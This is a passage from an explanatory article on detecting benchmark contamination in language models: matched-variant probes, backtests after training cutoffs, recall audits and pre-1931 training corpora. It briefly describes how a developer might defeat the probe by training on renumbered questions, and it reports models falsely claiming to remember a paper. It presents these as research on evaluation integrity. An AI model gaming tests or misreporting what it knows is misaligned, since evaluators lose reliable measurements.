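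Their method, the Zero-CoT Probe, therefore prevents the model from reasoning. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) With an open model, the tester begins the model's reply with a phrase announcing the final answer, so the answer has to come next. With a closed model, the tester can only tell it to reply with just the answer. This instruction usually works. On the original MATH-500 problems, GPT-4o skipped the reasoning 94% of the time and GPT-5.1 99%.

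The probe separates memory from the ability to solve a problem internally by comparing the original question with a matched variant, a rewritten example with the same structure and difficulty but a different correct answer. In the question about the stack of books, Maria's version only rewords Jack's and keeps the answer of 160 pages. Emily's version is a matched variant because its new numbers change the answer to 270.

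One language model writes the variants. It changes the story, replaces the numbers with others of roughly the same size, and recalculates the solution. Two other models then check each variant, which enters the test only if both accept it.

Lan and colleagues tried the probe on two models whose developers had reported training them on the practice questions of MATH and GSM8K. For comparison, they used GSM1K, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K that appeared after both models' training cutoffs. The table gives the percentage of questions the models answered correctly without reasoning.

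| Model and test | Original | Reworded | Matched variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3 | 43.1 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3 | 30.0 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.7 | 27.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 23.3 | not tested | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16.0 | not tested | 18.3 |

Qwen2.5-Math scored 18 points lower on the MATH variants than on the originals. New wording accounts for 6 of these points, and new numbers for the other 12. On GSM1K, which it could not have memorised, it scored only about 1 point lower on the variants, and DeepSeek-Math scored slightly higher.

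The practice questions are an easy case, because the developers deliberately trained on them. The researchers also examined the test questions that people use to compare models. Without reasoning, GPT-4o got 38.0% of MATH-500 right and 32.9% of the variants. GPT-5.1 got 39.6% and 37.6%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Qwen2.5-Math scored 34.0% on MATH-500 and 32.4% on its variants. The small gap is surprising because Wu, Zhang and colleagues had found that a model of the same family could finish more than half of the MATH-500 questions word for word. So a model may have memorized much of a test and still gain little from it when it has to answer at once. The exposure did show up in the model's probabilities, which testers can't see if they have only its replies. On average, the model gave the first token of the right answer a probability of 0.356 on the originals and 0.269 on the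 variants.

### From a p-value to a confidence score

A gap of a few points can arise by chance, so Lan and colleagues convert each gap into a "contamination confidence". They start with the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if exposure made no difference. When they count right answers, they use only the questions where the model got one version right and the other wrong. If the two versions are equally hard for the model, it should get each version right in about half of these questions.

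The next step uses the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the results are if the model is contaminated than if it isn't. A p-value doesn't fix the Bayes factor, but under standard assumptions it sets an upper limit:

largest Bayes factor = 1 ÷ (−e × *p* × ln *p*)

Here e is about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula applies when *p* is below 1/e, or about 0.37. For larger values, Lan and colleagues set the Bayes factor to 1, meaning that the results don't favour either explanation. If contamination was as likely as not before the test, then

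contamination confidence = Bayes factor ÷ (Bayes factor + 1)

Suppose *p* is 0.01. Its natural logarithm is −4.605, so the bottom of the fraction is 2.718 × 0.01 × 4.605, or 0.125. The Bayes factor is then at most 8, and the confidence is 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.89. If *p* is 0.001, the same steps give a Bayes factor of at most 53 and a confidence of about 0.98.

The score of 0.89 is the highest probability of contamination that the result can justify, assuming a prior probability of one half. The actual probability may be lower, because the score uses the upper limit of the Bayes factor, which is 8 here. A tester who started with a prior of 10% would have odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8 to 9, a probability of at most 47%. The score also can't fall below 0.5, however well the model does on the variants, so it can't be evidence that a model is clean.

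The score that Lan and colleagues present as a measure of how severe the contamination is mostly reflects how sure the tester can be that there is any. In one of their experiments, the gap between originals and variants was 10 points with 50, 100 and 1,000 questions, but the confidence rose from 0.58 to 0.79 to 1.00. A tester should therefore report the gap in points next to the confidence.

### Why the answer has to change

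A model that remembers a problem's answer can still use it if the problem is only reworded, but changing the problem so that its answer changes makes the memory useless or misleading. Singh's experiment with private answers had already shown that the effect of exposure can survive rewording. Lan and colleagues tested a case that testers are more likely to face, where the model has trained on rewordings and the test uses the originals. They took 4,344 competition problems from the Omni-MATH test and trained Qwen2.5-Math on six rewordings of each problem in one half of the set. Applied to the original problems and their matched variants, the probe gave a contamination confidence of 1.00 for the half the model had seen reworded and 0.55 for the other half.

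Reddy M and Karmakar used rewording alone to test for memory. They reworded 100 MMLU questions without changing the knowledge required, and expected a model that relied on familiar wording to do worse. GPT-4o's score rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. A fall would have suggested memory of the exact wording, but the rise doesn't rule out memory, because the model could have recognised the reworded questions and recalled their answers.

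A matched variant avoids this problem, but its score isn't quite what the model would have got without exposure, partly because the old answer can mislead the model. Suppose each question has two options, the variant always reverses which one is right, and a model whose intuition is right 60% of the time has memorised 30% of the original questions. It answers those from memory, so its score on the originals is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 72%. On the variants, it gives the old, now wrong answer to the same 30%, so its score is 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%. The 30-point gap overstates the effect of exposure on the original score, which rose by 12 points, from 60% to 72%.

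Remembering the original answer lowers a model's score on the variants less when the answer is a number, because a model with no memory of the question would often get it wrong anyway. A tester should still count how many of the wrong answers on the variants match the original answers. If many do, the score understates the model's intuition.

A variant can also overestimate a model's intuition. Emily's notebooks require the same calculation as Jack's books, so a model that has practised this type of problem keeps that advantage on the variant. Qwen2.5-Math scored 33.2% on the GSM8K variants and about 23% on GSM1K. GSM1K may be harder to answer without reasoning, but practice on GSM8K may also have helped the model on the variants.

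Lan and colleagues would not count that gain as contamination, because in their view a model that learns from renumbered examples and then solves a hidden variant has learned the underlying problem. Spiesberger and colleagues would ask whether the model can also apply the skill to other types of problem. The probe can't test this, because every variant is the same type of problem as its original.

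A developer who expects the probe might try to defeat it by training on renumbered questions. Lan and colleagues simulated this by training a model on three rewordings and three renumbered versions of each question. When answering without reasoning, the model still scored higher on the originals (39.2%) than on the hidden variants (28.6%). But the rewordings kept the original answers, so the model could still memorise them. Training on renumbered versions alone might have left a smaller gap.

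### Whether the variants are harder

The main objection to this method is that the variants may be harder than the originals, or worse questions. Test writers often choose convenient numbers, and a program that replaces them may produce awkward ones. Even a model that had never seen the test would then do worse on the variants, and the tester would wrongly attribute the difference to memory.

Lan and colleagues respond that scores under full reasoning were almost the same on both versions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model got nearly everything right, which left little room for a difference to show. Two questions can also be equally easy with written working but not in the head. If Emily had 5 notebooks in a stack 14 inches high, with 85 pages to the inch, the steps would be the same and the answer would be 238. This is no harder than the original with written working,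 but most people would find Jack's version much easier to do in their heads, because his 6 books make a stack of 12 inches, or exactly 2 inches each.

The researchers also asked five students to compare 200 pairs. The students judged the two problems equally hard in 187 pairs, the variant harder in 9, and the original harder in 4. They found an error in only two variants. But only one student looked at each pair, and a student with time to think may not notice what makes a problem hard to answer immediately.

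The most convincing check applies the same changes to questions the model has not seen. If the changes make questions harder, the model should lose points on these too. It lost very few on GSM1K, but those are school problems, and changing the numbers might lower scores more on competition problems. The half of Omni-MATH that the researchers kept out of the training does consist of competition problems, and the probe found no clear difference between them and their variants. Harder variants are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 18-point drop on MATH.

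A tester can build this check into the measurement by making variants of both suspect and new questions, then subtracting the drop in score on the new questions from the drop on the suspect ones. For example, if a model lost 18 points on the suspect questions and 3 on new ones of the same kind, memory could account for about 15 points.

### The cognitive reflection test

Researchers were rewriting famous puzzles before anyone developed the probe. The bat-and-ball puzzle belongs to the cognitive reflection test, a set of three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In another, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the task is to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is 5. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the task is to work out when it covers half the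 lake. The obvious answer is 24 days, but the correct answer is 47.

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) is the journal version of the study with the potato and the camera. The researchers wrote new puzzles because the models might have read the old ones, and because three puzzles are too few for meaningful statistics. They used 50 new puzzles of each type. An older model, GPT-3-davinci-003, solved 5% of them and gave the tempting wrong answer to 80%. The 455 people tested solved 38% and gave the tempting wrong answer to 55%. ChatGPT-4 solved 96% when it could reason.

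A model that has learned the method for one type of puzzle can still solve every new puzzle of that type, so the study also included 50 "semantic illusions", questions that contain a false assumption. The best-known example asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although Noah built it. A new one asks where on their bodies whales have their gills. No single method solves such questions, so they are better evidence of general judgement. ChatGPT-4 detected the false assumption in 88% of them, and GPT-3-davinci-003 in 18%.

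Hagendorff and colleagues didn't measure how much the original wording would have helped the models. *LogProber* (2024) later compared the probabilities a model assigned to the text of original and new puzzles. These differed significantly, which suggests that the model had seen the original puzzles in training, but doesn't show how much this helped it answer them.

*Illusions of reflection* (2025) sets a stricter standard for new puzzles. Each puzzle must have an obvious wrong answer and a single right answer that a person can reach by reflection, and it must differ in substance from every published puzzle. The potato and camera puzzle would probably fail the last condition, because only its objects and prices are new.

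Removing the trap from a puzzle tests whether a model can do the underlying arithmetic. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) rewrote the bat-and-ball puzzles without the phrase "more than", and GPT-3-davinci-003 got every one right. With the doubling removed from the lily-pad puzzles, it got 98% right. So the model could do the arithmetic, and its errors came from the trap.

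### Changing the method

A tester can also change a question so that the familiar method fails. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with "counterfactual tasks," which change one of the usual assumptions of a familiar task. For instance, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 showed some ability on the 11 counterfactual tasks, but it did consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary versions, even when it reasoned step by step.

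This doesn't mean that GPT-4 had memorised the ordinary questions. It had far more practice with the usual assumptions, and a person who adds well in base ten would also slow down in base nine. A counterfactual task shows how far a skill extends beyond familiar conditions. A matched variant is better for finding out whether a score came from having seen the question, because it keeps the rules the same.

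*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) applied a similar idea to the cognitive reflection test. The paper changed puzzles about people working together into puzzles about people walking together. More workers produce more goods, but more walkers don't cover a greater distance, so the number of people no longer matters. Claude 3's accuracy fell from 62% to 22%. Across the models, 52.8% of the errors on the changed puzzles came from including the number of people in the calculation, as the old method requires. This pattern of errors is more informative than the drop in accuracy, because puzzles that were merely harder or badly worded would have led to more varied mistakes.

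Riddles provide the most direct evidence that remembering a question can hurt. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the changed version, he rides out on Monday, so the only explanation needed is that Monday follows Sunday.

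Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question ten times without extended reasoning. On average, they got 84.9% of the riddles right but only 50.7% of the changed versions. Every model did worse on the changed versions, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell much less than the others'. In 90.8% of their errors on the changed versions, the models answered as if the question had a trick when it didn't.

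The researchers gave the same questions to 100 people, who got 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the changed versions right. People found the changed versions easier, which answers the objection that the models failed because those versions were harder. The changed versions are still rather odd, because asking "How is this possible?" about something ordinary suggests a catch. A model may have learned that questions in this style nearly always have one. That would be a general habit, and so a kind of intuition, even though it leads to wrong answers here.

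A general habit of looking for tricks doesn't fully explain the errors on changed riddles, because those errors varied with how well the model had memorised each original. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every riddle and asked it to continue. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to get the changed version right.

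The older GPT-3 model fell for the traps in the reflection puzzles but did well once they were removed. The models in the riddle study did well on the trick questions but badly once the tricks were removed, although the two studies used different questions. A test of trick questions alone would have shown only improvement over those years, so a fair test of quick judgement has to include similar questions without a trick.

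### Judgements without a right answer

The methods so far require the tester to know the right answer to the changed question, but some judgements, such as those about famous moral dilemmas, have no agreed answer. In the trolley problem, the driver of a runaway trolley can let it kill five workers or turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) explains that philosophers devised such cases because the main moral theories disagree about them. So the tester can't mark the model's verdict right or wrong, and the verdict may come from the model's memory of the large literature on the problem.

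A tester can still compare the famous case with a new one of the same structure. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) pairs the trolley problem with an equivalent choice in an airplane crash. Its trolley version closely follows Judith Jarvis Thomson's text, including a character called "Mrs. Foot", a joke about Philippa Foot, who introduced the problem. A model that has read the philosophy will almost certainly recognise it. If its verdict on the airplane case is quite different, its trolley verdict may be recited from memory.

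*Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) uses five established dilemmas and four new ones with a similar structure. In one new dilemma, Monica has to decide whether to let Aisha be first author of a paper although Monica did most of the work. Each dilemma comes with 12 considerations, each of which belongs to a stage in a theory of moral development. Researchers can therefore compare which considerations a model finds important across dilemmas, even though no verdict is correct. But the new dilemmas aren't matched one by one to the old ones, so a difference between the two sets could come from their subjects as well as from the model's familiarity with the old ones.

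If a model gives the same verdict on the famous case and the new one, the result is harder to interpret. The two cases have the same structure, so a model that connects the airplane case to the trolley problem can repeat the usual verdict. The tester therefore also needs a case that sounds like the famous one but differs in something that matters morally. In Thomson's text, the lone worker can't get off the track in time. If the tester changes this so that he can easily step aside, turning the trolley should kill nobody, and a model that still treats the choice as sacrificing one person for five is responding to the familiar story.

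Dillion and co-workers found a correlation of 0.95 between the moral ratings of GPT-3.5 and those of people across 464 published scenarios. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that the scenarios' wording was too familiar to the models. They changed a word or two in 30 of the scenarios to make the meaning very different, and collected ratings of both versions from people and models. The table shows average ratings for some of the pairs, where a negative number means that the act is wrong.

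| Original and changed scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator before an elderly neighbour gets in → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Always paying off debts before buying things for oneself → food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Breaking a wounded fighter's hand to gain information → taking his hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

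People's average rating of the beard scenario rose by 3.42 points, and the model's by 0.08. The model barely responded to a change that mattered to people. The comparison uses the change in people's ratings in place of a right answer, so no one has to decide how wrong it is to cut off someone's beard.

The model responded to at least one change, the wounded fighter's hand, slightly more than people did. An unchanged rating doesn't always mean that the model was reciting, since a reader could reasonably take "shave" for a typo of "shame". Some of the changed scenarios are absurd, such as the elderly mosquito, and people's ratings of them varied widely, so an average near zero may hide strong disagreement. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, and a stronger one might notice more of the changes.

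A good test would avoid such accidents by making the changed facts prominent, keeping the cases believable, and presenting both in the same way. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) asks whether models look more competent when the morally relevant facts have already been picked out for them, as in textbook dilemmas. If the famous case lists those facts and the new one scatters them through a long story, the verdicts may differ only because the model overlooked something. The tester should also show both cases to people, preferably people who don't know the famous one, and ask the model each question many times to see how much its answers vary by chance.

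### Results that nobody can recalculate

A tester can change the numbers in the question about Emily's notebooks and calculate the new answer, but this is rarely possible with research results. If a published trial compared two treatments at a certain dose, nobody can say what would have happened at twice the dose without running another trial. Hiding the drug's name leaves the answer unchanged, so a model that recognises the trial from its design can still use what it remembers. Hiding the name also removes information that a good judge would legitimately use.

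A tester can create variants of an experiment that is cheap to repeat. With small machine-learning programs like the ones Bansal and colleagues used, the tester could take a finding that the model may have read about, change the dataset or the size of the network, and run the experiment again. Sometimes the result would reverse, and those cases would best separate memory from judgement. The tester should keep the other cases too, because reversals are likely to be surprising, and a test made up only of surprises would make even a model with sound judgement look poor. Nobody will repeat a large clinical trial for the sake of a test, so for those trials the tester has to find results that the model could not have read.

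## Testing on results published after the model was trained

A model can't remember a result that was first published after its developer collected the training data. If a trial's outcome became public in June and the model's training cutoff was in March, a right answer comes from judgement or luck. Testers can therefore use experiments that are too expensive to repeat, as long as they confirm that the results came out after the cutoff.

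The surest method is to ask about an experiment before it finishes and then wait for the outcome. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this the gold standard in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, which reviews tests that ask models to predict world events. But waiting can take months or years, so most testers use a backtest, which asks about outcomes that people know today but didn't know at the model's cutoff. For research results, a careful backtest goes like this:

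1. Establish the cutoff. Start from the date the developer states, and treat the model's release date as the latest possible one.
2. Choose a period that begins a few months after the stated cutoff or, better, after the release.
3. Fix a rule for picking cases before looking at their outcomes, such as taking every trial that one journal reports in that period.
4. Look for the earliest public trace of each result, including preprints (versions that researchers post before a journal accepts them), talks and press releases. Drop the case if the trace is older than the period.
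5. Write the question from what people knew before the result, and remove anything that hints at the outcome.
6. Freeze the questions, answers, prompts and scoring rule before any model sees them, so that nobody can drop a question because a favoured model got it wrong.

### BrainBench

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, an early test of this kind. Each of its 200 pairs contains an original abstract from a 2023 issue of the *Journal of Neuroscience* and a copy in which a neuroscientist changed the result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases" or by swapping the roles of two brain regions. The neuroscientists kept the background and methods the same and had to change every sentence that would have revealed the original result.

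The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₜ) ÷ *t*)

Here *t* is the number of tokens, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to a token after reading the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

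The 15 models, all from 2022 and 2023, chose the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average. The 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time, or 66.2% counting only answers from those who rated their expertise on that question highest. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the changed results, so they were using the background and methods, and clumsy editing can't explain the whole score.

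To check whether the models had memorised the abstracts, the researchers computed a ratio for each text:

ratio = size after zlib compression ÷ perplexity

Zlib is an ordinary program for compressing files. It shrinks repetitive text much more than varied text, and its results don't depend on what a model was trained on. If a text is hard for zlib to compress but easy for the model to predict, the model may have memorised it. Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, which appears all over the web, had a high ratio of compression difficulty to prediction difficulty, as expected, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

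This check can easily miss a text that the model has read only once or twice. The developers of Galactica, one of the models, had documented its training data, so the researchers could compare preprints it had read with later ones it couldn't have read. The ratios for the two groups overlapped heavily. The researchers suggest that the models absorb scientific articles as general patterns and don't store them one by one. But the ratio may be too crude to detect what the models stored. If so, a normal ratio for BrainBench is very weak evidence that the abstracts were new to them.

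Later work suggests the check is even weaker. Zhang and Stadie (2026), reviewing this research in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, report that tests of whether a text was in the training data barely beat chance on models trained at full scale. Some earlier tests seemed to work only because the seen and unseen texts came from different periods.

The BrainBench team got much better evidence by training models from scratch, only on neuroscience articles from 2002 to 2022, leaving out preprints and the test items. The smallest of these models, with 124 million parameters, scored 63%, about the same as the experts, and one with 774 million scored 72%. These scores can't come from having read the abstracts, so they show that a model can beat the experts without exposure to the test. They don't prove that memory contributed nothing to the full 81.4%, because the larger models differ in both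 size and training data. The team also reports 82.5% for Phi-3, a Microsoft model released in April 2024, after all the abstracts had appeared, so memory could have contributed to its score.

### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

The BrainBench team also compared the models' performance on abstracts from early and late 2023, because preprints of the early ones were more likely to be in the training data. The models did no better on the early abstracts. Testers often make a similar comparison between questions settled before and after a model's training cutoff. If the model does better on the earlier questions, they suspect it remembers the answers.

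Zhang and Stadie tested models on questions about world events from a collection called ForecastBench. They kept only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four of the five leading models still did significantly better on the older half of the questions. A model knows most about the world around the time of its cutoff, and that knowledge goes out of date, so it scores lower on later questions even if no answers have leaked.

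Equal scores on old and new questions don't prove that a test is free of leakage either. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone are consistent with any amount of leakage, from none up to the most that the scoring rule allows. In BrainBench, for example, the early abstracts might have been slightly harder, and memory of them might have raised scores to the level of the later ones.

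Even a vague memory of an event can improve a model's score a lot. ForecastBench measures error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a model with no memory of an event would give it a 60% chance, and the event happened. Its error is (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.04. In general, moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes *w*(2 − *w*) of the error, so *w* = 0.3 removes 51%.

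To measure leakage, a tester needs information from outside the test. One option is to look for a sudden drop in performance at the model's training cutoff, since general knowledge should fade gradually whereas memory of outcomes stops there. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's forecasts with ones that older OpenAI models had made before the events, and found that GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 on the Brier scale at its December 2025 cutoff. The estimate relies on only 60 questions from before the cutoff.

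Another option is a control model that can't have learned any of the answers:

leakage = (tested model's score on earlier questions − its score on later ones) − (the same difference for the control)

The control must be about as good as the tested model at using recent knowledge. With GPT-5 as the control, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious. When they used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo instead, the leakage estimate for their main model rose to 0.055, because the weak control gained little from recent knowledge and the formula counted the missing gain as leakage.

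The results with the better control don't rule out smaller leaks, since the method could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.046 to 0.098. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on invented news reports that gave away the answers, and 16 reports per question improved its score by only about 0.04.

### Asking what the model remembers

A recall audit checks each paper separately by asking the model about it. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, October 2026) uses one. It measures how much help a model needs to arrive at the main idea of a paper it hasn't read. The model asks multiple-choice questions and gives each possible answer a probability, then a second model with knowledge of the paper picks the answer. An answer with probability *p* counts as −log₂ *p* bits of help, so an answer given a 50% chance counts as 1 bit and one given a 1 in 8 chance counts as 3 bits.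 A model that had read the paper would need very little help, so the researchers had to remove any papers the models could already recall.

The model received only a paper's title and had to describe the paper's problem, method, technical approach and findings. If the title had a colon, the model received only the part before it, because subtitles often describe the method. Another model compared the reply with a private summary of the paper and scored the match from 0 to 100.

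The researchers first tried the audit on Claude Opus 5 with 849 papers from May 2023 to August 2026 that had each topped Hugging Face's daily list of papers. The average score was 87.9 for papers from November 2025 and 52.6 for those from December. They therefore excluded any paper on which one of their models scored 80 or more, and used only papers from March 2026 onwards. This left 40 papers for developing the method and 87 for the test. On those 87, the models' average scores ranged from 1.5 for GPT-6 Astra to 27.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

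The large drop in December is good evidence that the audit measures memory, because papers are unlikely to have become that much harder to guess in a month. The drop also provides an independent estimate of the model's cutoff. However, a limit of 80 catches only detailed recall. A score of 60 may come from partial memory, which can provide most of the benefit. The test papers' low averages make widespread memory unlikely, but averages can hide a few papers with much higher scores.

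A high score doesn't always come from memory either. If a title almost gives the idea away, a model with good intuition may guess the rest, and the audit will then remove the kind of paper on which the model's judgement is best. A very low score can mean the model refused to guess, which may be why GPT-6 Astra scored so much lower than the others. The published scores also cover Fable 5 rather than the newer Fable 5.1, which the researchers went on to test.

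### Predicting the hidden experiments of four safety papers

An exchange between researchers in August 2026 showed that recall audits can go badly wrong. To test whether models could plan AI safety research, one team showed each model the main findings of four recent papers and asked it to predict the follow-up experiments, which were hidden. Seven models made up to 64 proposals per paper, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged which proposals matched a hidden experiment. Together, the models predicted all 8 hidden experiments in *Model Spec Midtraining* but only 2 of 7 in *Conditional Misalignment*.

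The team believed all four papers had appeared after the models' training cutoffs, but also checked whether the models remembered them. They showed each model the papers with the experiments removed and asked whether it recognised each paper or could recall what was missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 said they remembered one paper, *Alignment Pretraining*, so the team left those two models' results out of the total for that paper.

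Another researcher pointed out that this was impossible. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, two months before the paper, and Sonnet 4.6's stated cutoff was May 2025. It was also odd that two of the weaker models claimed to remember a paper that the stronger ones did not. The models had most likely made up their memories. This fits a warning in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) that models can't reliably judge which period their knowledge comes from. For the same reason, a model that had absorbed a paper's results might not recognise where it learned them, so a real leak could be missed.

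As a second check, the team gave each model a paper's title and asked it to name the authors. No model named any author of *Alignment Pretraining*, which supported the objection. Six of the seven models named one author of *Model Spec Midtraining*, but it was always "Li", a very common surname. *Conditional Misalignment* has five authors, and three models named four of them. Those four had written a well-known earlier paper on the same subject, and no model named the fifth, who was new to the group. The team also kept the best of each model's four attempts at each paper, which made lucky guesses more likely. Even when a model does know who wrote a paper, it may not know the results.

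The critic suggested giving the model the paper's title and authors, asking for as many details as possible, and making the same request to an older model that can't have read the paper. The older model's score shows how well a model can do by guessing. The details should be impossible to guess. When the critic asked Fable about one of his own papers from before its cutoff, it recalled that a model in the paper wrote type hints (a kind of label in program code) during evaluation but not in ordinary use. It's hard to see how Fable could have worked that out from the title.

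A newer model may also be better at guessing, so a higher score than the older model's isn't enough to prove memory. The tester can correct for this by giving both models some papers that came out after either of them:

excess recall = (new model − old model, on the suspect paper) − (new model − old model, on papers neither can have read)

Suppose the newer model scores 45 on the suspect paper and the older one scores 20, while on the unread papers they average 30 and 18. The newer model leads by 25 points on the suspect paper and by 12 on the unread ones. Better guessing accounts for 12 points of the lead on the suspect paper, and the other 13 may come from memory. A gap on one paper could be chance, so each model should answer several times. Like any check for exposure, this one also needs to be tried on papers that the newer model has certainly read.

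The critic thought none of the models had memorised any of the papers, and that using only four papers was a bigger problem for the results. The scoring is also a problem, because it counts a sensible experiment as a failure if it differs from the one in the paper.

### Leaks that remain

Stated cutoffs aren't exact. Developers publish them to warn users that a model's knowledge may be out of date, not to tell testers which questions are new. They may describe only the main training data and leave out conversations and ratings collected later. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it said it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a lucky guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.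 Even so, a model's denial is poor evidence that it doesn't know something.

Developers can also add newer facts to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. One version of Claude had a November 2024 cutoff, but its system prompt reportedly mentioned that Donald Trump became president in January 2025. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the release date instead if it comes soon after the cutoff. Testers with access to a model's probabilities can also estimate the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a method that measures perplexity on successive monthly versions of Wikipedia pages to find when the model's knowledge ends.

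Whether a test set is recent enough depends on the model being tested. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. To guard against the model remembering results, they added a test set from papers published in 2024 or later. But the model they started from, Qwen3-8B, came out in 2025, so its training data may well have included many of the 2024 papers.

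A paper's results can also become public long before its publication date. Galactica's cutoff was July 2022, but a journal article published in January 2023 could have been online as a preprint before that cutoff. The BrainBench comparison of early and late articles tests for this only indirectly. Checking the date each article first became public would be more reliable.

Search tools can show a model the results that the training cutoff was meant to keep from it. A tester can tell a search engine to return only older pages, but Paleka and colleagues found that this often fails. A search for the Japanese peace group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page that mentioned its Nobel Prize, which was announced in October, because the page had changed after its listed date. The order of the results can leak information too. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December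 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. Filtering out pages that mention later events doesn't fix the order, so a safer tool would search a fixed archive with a method that uses no information from later events. For a test of intuition, turning search off is simpler.

The choice of questions can give away answers even if the model knows nothing about the period. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because a no couldn't be known until 2040. The same thing happens if a tester in 2025 uses the old question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset had this flaw, and at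 least 10% in another. Testers can avoid it by using only questions that would be settled by the time of the test whichever way they turned out.

Questions written from news reports have a related problem, because reporters rarely write about events that didn't happen. One dataset asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even simple classifiers could answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

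Published research probably has the same bias, since journals prefer positive results. A model could then score well by always predicting success. To reduce the bias, a tester could start from a register of planned trials and include every trial due to finish in the period, published or not. The report should also give the score of a rule that always predicts success.

Questions from the same few months may depend on the same event. Many forecasts about American politics in 2025, for example, depended on who won the 2024 election, so a model that based all its forecasts on the right candidate winning would look like a superb forecaster. A set of research results can have this weakness if many of the experiments test the same popular method. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

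### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can avoid waiting for new results by training a model only on text from before a chosen year. Any later discovery can then be a test question. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions like the helicopter (patented in 1935) or xerography (1942).

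Models of this kind are called "contamination-free by construction", but talkie is not entirely free of later knowledge. An earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws, and the current one knows some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. A few documents in the archives have the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. A program that looked for words from later periods missed some of these.

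Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to filter more strictly for TypewriterLM, the model introduced in *A Language Model from 1913*. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913. Modern knowledge can also get in when such a model is taught to answer questions, because the example answers usually come from living people or current models. TypewriterLM's example answers therefore use only words from the old source text, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". Levine and colleagues instead used a Claude model to judge talkie's replies, and they accept that this gave talkie some modern habits.

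Luo, Shinnick and colleagues used descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 to test whether the cutoff held. Models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model's probabilities varied little with the date of the event. The comparison with a modern model is necessary because later events might be harder to predict for other reasons, such as unfamiliar vocabulary.

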